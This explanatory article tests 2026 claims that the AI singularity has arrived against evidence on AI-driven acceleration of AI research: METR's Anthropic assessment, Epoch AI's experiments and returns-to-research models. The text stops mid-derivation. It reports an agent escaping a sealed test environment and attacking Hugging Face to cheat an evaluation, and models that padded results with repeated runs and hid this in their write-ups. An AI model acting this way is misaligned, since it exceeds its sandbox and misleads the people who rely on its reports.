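# Claims of an imminent AI singularity, and how they compare with expert forecasts

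## What the claim says and what its words mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Writers have speculated about it since the 1950s, and most of them describe artificial intelligence (AI) as the main cause. In their account, once machines are good at designing machines, each generation could build a better one in less time, until people could no longer follow the changes. For decades, mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction authors discussed the idea. In 2026, the heads of some companies that build advanced AI began using the word to describe the present.

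### The statements of 2026

Elon Musk, whose companies include Tesla and the AI developer xAI, was the earliest to make the claim. In January 2026 he wrote on the social network X that "we have entered the Singularity", and he called 2026 its year. Quantum Zeitgeist's *The Compute Singularity and Quantum Computing's Inevitable Role* reports that he was replying to engineers amazed by AI tools that do years of work in weeks. He repeated the claim on the podcast Moonshots, which the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) covered on 7 January, as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. There he likened the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can turn back. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year", or within one more year at most, according to The Star's *Elon Musk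 says 'singularity' is here* (2026). By early February he had softened the claim, describing a new social network for AI agents as the beginning of the singularity, as Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*. In late July he was again writing "We are in the Singularity".

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, used a more careful image when he closed the keynote of Google's developer conference on 19 May with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that the wording was deliberate and that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". That definition doesn't fit the image well, since a person in the foothills has not reached the mountain. A week later, Axios reported in *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he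 admitted choosing somewhat provocative terms to make governments and economists pay attention. He used the image again in June, at an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) co-hosted, and said that in ten years people would realise where they had been standing.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the bluntest statement. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on an episode of the podcast Relentless released on 25 July. "This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues used to talk about it over lunch "in a very not-serious way". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation. Brian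 Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that the incident did not prove the singularity had arrived, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down.

Then, on 6 December, Altman said on The a16z Show, the podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with his July 2026 remark that humanity was already inside it, and harder still with his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Most likely, Altman uses the word for a period without clear boundaries and was not reporting a dated event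 in any of the three remarks.

All of these men have led companies that gain when investors and customers believe that AI is about to change everything. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026) interpreted Musk's claims as an attempt to associate Tesla with enthusiasm about AI while its car sales fell. The men's statements could still be true, and Altman spent part of the December interview asking AI companies to agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself, which is not obviously promotional. But because of their commercial interest, the statements are weak evidence until someone says what would make them true.

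The journalists who reported these claims disagree about what "singularity" means. ABC News explained Altman's July remark as a claim that AI can now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in Fortune about the same remark, took the singularity to be the point at which AI surpasses humans. In December, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) described it as a turning point at which AI escapes human control and comprehension, and added that it has no agreed measurable threshold. These are three separate events, and any one of them could happen without the other two.

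### Five terms that run together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are both levels of ability. AGI is AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work, though the exact definition varies between surveys and forecasts. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that could replace a competent accountant, programmer and translator would be well on its way to counting as AGI but still far from superintelligent.

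Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, repeatedly and with little human guidance. Those last two conditions distinguish it from AI that only helps human engineers. Hassabis told Axios in May that he saw only "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make human engineers much more productive. Axios reported in the summer, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. In December, Altman also spoke of full recursive self-improvement as a future possibility, a button that somebody might press, and said he was not very confident that pressing it would go well.

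An intelligence explosion is a run of improvements in which each better AI system builds the next one sooner, so that years of progress fit into months or less. Recursive self-improvement could drive such a run, but if each new advance is harder to find than the last, self-improving AI might instead progress at a steady pace or slow down. AI researchers also argue over whether "takeoff", which Fortune (2025) explained as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, would be slow or fast. Altman seemed to side with those who expect a slow takeoff when he called his essay *The Gentle Singularity*.

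"Singularity" describes how events would look to people on the outside, who could no longer follow or predict them. An intelligence explosion is one way to get there. Superintelligence might also arrive without an explosion, through small steps over fifty years of ordinary human research. Whether that would count as a singularity depends on which tradition's definition one uses.

### Where the word comes from

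In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often because its value grows without limit. For example, 1/(10 − t) grows without limit as t rises toward 10, and has no value at 10. Exponential growth has no such point, however fast it is. A quantity that doubles every year is still finite on any given date.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word "singularity" into discussions of human affairs in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his friend, who had helped to found modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading toward an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage does not mention intelligent machines.

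In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument establishes that the machine could build a better one, but not that each successive machine would arrive sooner than the last. Good also began from a machine that already beats people at everything, whereas the claims of 2026 begin from AI that is good at AI research and need a further step to get from there to everything else.

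Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do the same, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He added that he could be wrong if hardware progress leveled off because nobody managed to automate the increasingly complex work of hardware design.

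Vinge insisted that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", whereas von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress. Without minds greater than human ones, Vinge expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The dates that most people now quote come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a singularity around 2045, when people and computers would in effect merge. He bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so the pace of change grows exponentially. When one technology nears its physical limits, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and exponential growth continues. Kurzweil treats this as a regularity in the historical record, but such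 a regularity may not continue, so the word "law" overstates it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has written about the subject since the 1990s, divided ideas about the singularity into three schools (Yudkowsky, 2007). "Singularity" can mean that technology keeps speeding up (accelerating change), that the future becomes impossible to predict (the event horizon), or that AI enters a loop of improving itself (the intelligence explosion). The discussion forum LessWrong pairs these schools with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. People often assert all three ideas at once, but they are hard to reconcile. The strong form of accelerating change holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict it fairly well. That is close to the opposite of Vinge's claim that prediction breaks down.

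### A test case

AI could plausibly double the speed of AI research while daily life hardly changes. Axios argued that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take much longer to reach everyone else, because companies have to redesign how they work, governments have to build expertise, and workers have to decide when to trust the systems.

AI is helping to make better AI, which is one ingredient of a self-improvement loop, but a single doubling of research speed is not an explosion. Suppose a company needs twelve months to produce each new generation of its model, and AI cuts that to six. With no further speedup, ten generations take five years instead of ten, which is a large but steady gain. If every generation instead doubles the speed of research again, the intervals are six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the total never exceeds a year, however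 many generations there are. That is a singularity in the mathematical sense, at least on paper. You couldn't tell from the first doubling alone which course the company was on.

The case does not meet the event-horizon sense, because a forecaster who learned of the doubling could halve the waiting times in an existing forecast and keep using it. Vinge would also object that nothing in the case requires a mind greater than a human one. His description of a glut of riches that is not absorbed fits the case fairly well.

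It is harder to decide whether this case supports the accelerating change school. One field has sped up, and Kurzweil could fairly point to that. But the school's claim covers technology and human life broadly, and human life has, by stipulation, barely changed. The case would support the general claim only if progress sped up further and the acceleration spread somewhat beyond AI.

The case satisfies part of one sense of "singularity" and a narrow version of another, but fails the sense that gives the word most of its force. It easily meets the looser standards of 2026. ABC News' definition requires only that the technology can improve itself. In Altman's gentle version, daily life goes on looking normal, so a lack of visible change cannot be evidence against the claim. Each new ability that AI acquires can also count as another sign that the transformation has come, as Quiroz-Gutierrez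 observed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, doubts that later generations will ever pick out a single moment as the singularity. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he called Hassabis's "foothills" the safer claim, and it is safer partly because it commits Hassabis to so little.

### The argument as a chain of premises

It is more useful to set aside the word "singularity" and ask what would have to be true for AI to advance beyond human understanding within a few years. Answering that requires some background on how current AI works.

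The systems in question are neural models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Older programs followed rules that somebody had written down. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. Training begins with random weights. The model predicts the next fragment of a real text, and the training program measures the error and nudges each weight in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this over trillions of fragments. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

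Data supply the texts and the tasks. Computing power limits how large the model can be and how much it can learn from. By a common rule of thumb, the main training stage takes six arithmetic operations per weight per fragment, so a model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Researchers contribute methods that produce a more capable model from the same data and computing power. They find these methods mostly by training many smaller models to see what works, so testing even a good idea requires computing power.

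If AI could do that research, its output would feed back into its own making. The full claim then depends on five premises.

1. Neural models can take over AI research. Writing code faster is not enough for this, since someone also has to choose the questions and judge the answers. According to Axios, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, says that Claude already helps to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

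2. Each gain brings the next one sooner. Vinge assumed as much when he wrote that superhuman minds would create still better ones "on a still-shorter time scale". For that to happen, AI has to become better at research faster than the remaining problems become harder.

3. Computing power will not hold the loop back. Researchers at Forethought, who study the transition to advanced AI, distinguish an explosion that runs on better software alone from one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and from one that needs AI to speed up chip production as well. Software has the shortest delays, while chip production has to wait for new factories. Some people invoke quantum computers here as a way around the limit.

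4. Skill at AI research carries over to everything else. Altman's December list of possible inventions included new chips, nanobots and space elevators, and he expected the common cold to disappear. He also granted that experts disagree widely about how far AI can speed up biology, where experiments are slow and data scarce.

5. All this happens within a few years. Musk's Davos forecast gave AI until the end of 2027 to become smarter than any human. Hassabis told Axios that he expected AGI around 2030 and possibly in 2029. Kurzweil has human-level AI in 2029 but the singularity only in 2045. Altman, according to Sanders, said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029.

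The conclusion requires every premise to hold, so it is less likely than any single premise. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all five together only about a 33 percent chance. Weaker claims need fewer premises. AI could transform the AI industry without its skill carrying over to medicine or construction, and the first four premises could all hold even if the process took forty years. The claim that the singularity has already begun is stronger than a forecast, because it implies that AI's takeover of research and the shrinking intervals between advances should be visible now.

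### The quantum version

The idea that quantum computers will supply the computing power for this mostly circulates outside the large AI companies. In an August podcast episode, *Quantum computing + AI + agents = AGI?*, the technology writer John Koetsier (2026) asked whether frontier AI, AI agents and quantum computing might together amount to at least a weak form of AGI. A physicist who writes as Quantum TechScribe made a fuller case on the news site Quantum Zeitgeist soon after Musk's January posts.

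That author starts from the growth of computing. The computation that goes into large language models has risen about fivefold a year, or roughly 15,000-fold over six years. The author accepts that ordinary "classical" hardware will keep improving, but says it has fundamental limits and eventually won't sustain this growth. Quantum computers work with qubits, physical systems that can be in combinations of the states 0 and 1. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, which for 50 qubits is more than a quadrillion. The author sees this as an exponentially larger space in which to compute and, in Kurzweil's terms, treats quantum computing as the next technology to take over when the present one reaches its limits.

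The last part of the argument is a feedback loop, in which AI helps physicists find better materials for quantum hardware and correct its errors, and the improved quantum computers then train more powerful AI. The author expects classical computers to keep "the vast majority of tasks" and concedes that present quantum computers are noisy, error-prone and small. The author replies that people said similar things about the computers of the 1950s, and steady improvement proved them wrong.

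Much of this is reasonable. AI already assists quantum research, which is half of the loop, and the article cites machine-learning methods from Yale and Emory that identify complex quantum phases of matter in minutes instead of months. The article gives no support for the other half. It names no method by which a quantum computer would train a neural model faster, and a large space of states does not provide one, since measuring the result of a quantum calculation reveals only a small part of that space. Quantum Zeitgeist also has an interest in the subject, because it covers the quantum industry and depends on readers' enthusiasm for it. Around the same time, it was running exclusives on IBM and D-Wave, both of which sell quantum computing. The most prominent person the article cites on timing is Sundar Pichai, who compared the state of quantum computing to that of AI five years earlier,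 and whose company, Google, builds quantum chips.

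## Whether neural models are already speeding up AI research

The argument for a singularity assumes that neural models can take over AI research. People often defend this assumption with evidence for a weaker claim, that AI helps human researchers. As of late 2026, the evidence that AI speeds up research is a good deal stronger than the evidence that AI can do research by itself.

### Why the speed-up is hard to measure

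Anthropic has published figures on its own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. These figures measure how much work passes through the AI, and they can't be used to work out how much sooner the next model will arrive. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity over quality.

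A better test would be an experiment that times some programmers working with AI and others working without it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, ran such an experiment with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI made them about 20 percent slower. It began a larger experiment that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its results. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helps those developers most, the experiment underestimates the speed-up. Other developers ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on any single task became a poor measure of how fast they worked.

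Surveying people is easier, but METR (2026) had already criticized that method in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR judged that the company's staff survey offered little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal Anthropic data on benchmark scores, training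 compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no money, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original to put many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, on one scale. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it as a basket of more than 40. A plain average of the scores would mislead, since models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. The index therefore gives every model an ability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and assumes that the model's score will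 be close to

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A program then searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it.

This curve is S-shaped, so equal gains in score are not equal gains in ability. On a single benchmark, going from 95 to 98 percent represents the same gain in ability as going from 50 to 72 percent. Near the top of the curve, the result depends heavily on small differences in score and on what the analyst assumes about the hardest questions. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly "saturated", meaning that the best models already get almost everything right. This is a general problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

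METR compared how fast scores on the index rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. It found that they now rise 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, Anthropic would make roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly anything had changed, so the index alone can't settle the question.

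When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Also, if Anthropic's progress happened to be slow before late 2025, ordinary progress afterwards would look like acceleration.

METR became more confident that the change was lasting after it included unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the old rate of progress before and after it. METR added models that Anthropic was using only internally, dating each by the day most employees got access to it. With these included, the scores keep climbing along the steeper line, and an earlier estimate of about 1.7,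 from one of Anthropic's model reports, rises to 1.9.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The team said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The judgment drew on evidence beyond the index, much of it secret.

### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

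Little public evidence supports the 80 percent figure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, consistent with what it had written about surveys in May.

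In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. She still accepts its conclusion and considers the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged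 that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a description of what makes research faster would help any competitor, but readers cannot judge how strong the case for METR's conclusions is without the missing evidence.

An outsider can run public benchmarks on Anthropic's released models, fit an index to the scores and check whether the rate of improvement changes. But outsiders can't rerun the tests on the unreleased models, whose results were much of the reason an apparent jump came to be seen as a trend, or check the inference that AI caused the faster progress. On both points, the public has to trust METR. There is some reason to, since METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and disclosed a potential conflict of interest. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the work and declined it, and a colleague without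 that conflict reviewed the person's contribution. However, METR says it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions, which gives it an incentive to soften its criticism.

### The experiment-compute objection

METR did not publicly rule out unusually fast growth in experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas rather than to train the final model. Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that experiment compute probably explains about as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does.

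He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, they produce more ideas worth testing, and a company that refused to give them more computing power would waste the gain. He writes that it would be "crazy" for Anthropic to see its researchers speed up drastically and not buy them more experiments. So a large effect from AI is unlikely to coincide with ordinary growth in experiment compute, although the 80 percent figure seems to require both.

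To put numbers on this, Tadepalli borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he gives it as

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45,

where labor includes work by people and by AI. Each input is useful only so far as the other keeps up. If experiment compute is twice what the trend would predict and labor stays the same, software progress goes up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Overall progress also depends on training compute, so it rises less, by about 1.24 times on Tadepalli's calculation. After allowing for a realistic expansion of experiment compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below one half.

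He also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as the Slack polls suggest. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30 percent of the team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff, which Tadepalli reckons implies that they work about 1.3 times as fast with the newest AI. The survey probably understates the total benefit, because it compares new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. Even so, 1.3 is far below both 12 and the several-fold speed-up of researchers that METR's overall figure seems to imply.

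The objection is a good one, but Tadepalli hasn't seen Anthropic's accounts either. He infers how the company must have used its computing power from what would have been sensible. METR saw internal data on training compute in each area of model development and may have had an answer it could not publish. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the project Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between improving its models and making them safe. That check would not have isolated experiment compute, but it would have given outsiders a little more information about how Anthropic uses its computing power.

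How much of the acceleration to credit to AI also depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI set off the whole acceleration, including the part that came from the extra chips. Someone who wants to know whether AI matters at Anthropic could reasonably count all of it. For the singularity argument, the source of the acceleration matters because copying an AI researcher is much cheaper than doubling a company's stock of chips. Acceleration that depends on buying hardware can continue only while there is enough money, factory capacity and electricity.

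### Tests of AI working alone

METR studied people working with AI. Two other groups gave AI a research problem and left it to get on with it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI used two models that had never seen the paper on this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Each had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method.

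GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and it seems to have copied earlier techniques it already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model partway through training), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. A person would have had to check everything, which uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

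Before Epoch AI finished, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, though its output didn't mention this. None of the models matched the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method, but gave up after several experiments went badly, wrongly concluding that it didn't work. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, along with having them.

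Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents still more freedom. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have looked up the answers. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables of data has learned to expect. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments, and access to the open web. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

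The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the two papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is a strong accept.

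The agents started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they tested these on small samples, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them when the first results were disappointing. The agent with the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a handful of signals for its detector, found that they failed, and argued that no such signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and those reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and never started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

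A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for agents, produced much the same faults. The study covered only two questions, however, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Their collaborators had more varied views, but their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was only 30 percent.

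### How both can be true

METR's finding is compatible with these failures because AI can speed up research without being able to do it independently. Suppose a researcher spends four days of a five-day week writing code and running experiments, and one day deciding what to try. If AI makes the four days of coding and experiments ten times faster, the week's work takes 1.4 days, so the researcher gets about 3.6 times as much done. The AI could do this without having an original idea. But the decisions would still take a day even if the other work took no time, so the researcher could get at most five times as much done. Anthropic's researchers describe something like the faster coding and experiments in this example, saying that trying an idea now takes little effort.

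Current AI is best at tasks where somebody has specified the goal and a program can check the result, such as making training code run faster. It is much worse at deciding whether a question is worth asking, or whether a failed experiment means a bad idea or a bad test. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which are the work AI helps with most and make up most of the benchmarks in the index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how far the findings apply to messier work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

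Nobody knows how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty about their own study. If a company can get most of its gains by running thousands of small experiments to raise well-defined scores, then agents that can't write a good NeurIPS paper might still automate most of the work that matters. If progress depends on occasional new methods that nobody had specified, the failures in the controlled tests matter much more. METR's evidence fits either possibility, since people supplied the judgment throughout.

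The controlled tests also lag behind the newest models. Kirgis and colleagues used models from the first half of 2026, whereas METR's data include models that Anthropic had not yet released in October. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's experiment but would not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol fell short. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast and plan to repeat the test, so the results are best read as describing mid-2026.

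### What people still do

At Anthropic, engineers now direct and review code that Claude writes. People still supply the most important ideas in model training. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions there on its own, though researchers told it of "signs of life". The experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the hardest jobs to hand over are choosing a question, designing a test that could answer it, noticing when an approach is hopeless, and checking that a reported gain is real.

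Anthropic has some evidence to the contrary. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Kirgis and colleagues note that a language model judged whether these sessions succeeded. In their own experiments, AI reviewers correctly rejected the papers, but their reviews were consistently more lenient than those of human experts, so a success rate based on an AI's judgment may be too high.

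OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that they log 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, up from less than one in June. Agent-workdays measure effort, though, and an agent can spend many of them on an idea that a person would have dropped. As agents take over the easily automated tasks, the remaining tasks fill more of each researcher's day and may come to limit how fast research moves. Epoch AI has begun to track this by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

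### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about managing the dangers of its models, formally defines when AI has "dramatically accelerated" the company's progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, two conditions must hold. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's automation of research is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

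In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. The private version that METR read was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under two and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", which seems right, since the uncertainty is much larger than the 0.03 gap between that figure and two.

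METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic then told investors in its stock-market listing papers that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

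The public evidence does not quite establish that. METR's figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. A faster baseline would give a smaller multiple. Tadepalli's objection applies to the second condition, because the policy requires Anthropic to set aside inputs such as more experiment compute. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, a low standard that METR's judgment easily meets. The threshold also measures only speed, so Anthropic could cross it while its researchers still chose every experiment, and the first premise of the singularity argument would remain unproven.

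## Whether each improvement would bring a faster one

Suppose AI could already do all of a company's AI research and cost no more to run than today's systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could then do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that the chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that AI agents use on a research task that takes a person a working day.

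The pace of progress would almost certainly jump at first. The second premise of the singularity argument concerns whether it would then keep rising, hold steady or fade. Better software gives the company more and better automated researchers. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Economists weighed these two effects in other industries long before the current AI boom, and most recent work on AI uses their equations.

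### A model with one unknown

Call the level of AI software S, and think of it as the amount of research that a fixed stock of chips can do. Call the total research effort that has ever gone into that software R. The model assumes that

S = R^r.

The exponent r, the returns parameter, is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of R. If r is 2, doubling the total effort quadruples S. If r is 0.5, doubling S takes four times the total effort.

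A second assumption closes the loop. If AI does all the research and the company has a fixed number of chips, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

dR/dt = kS = kR^r,

where k is a constant.

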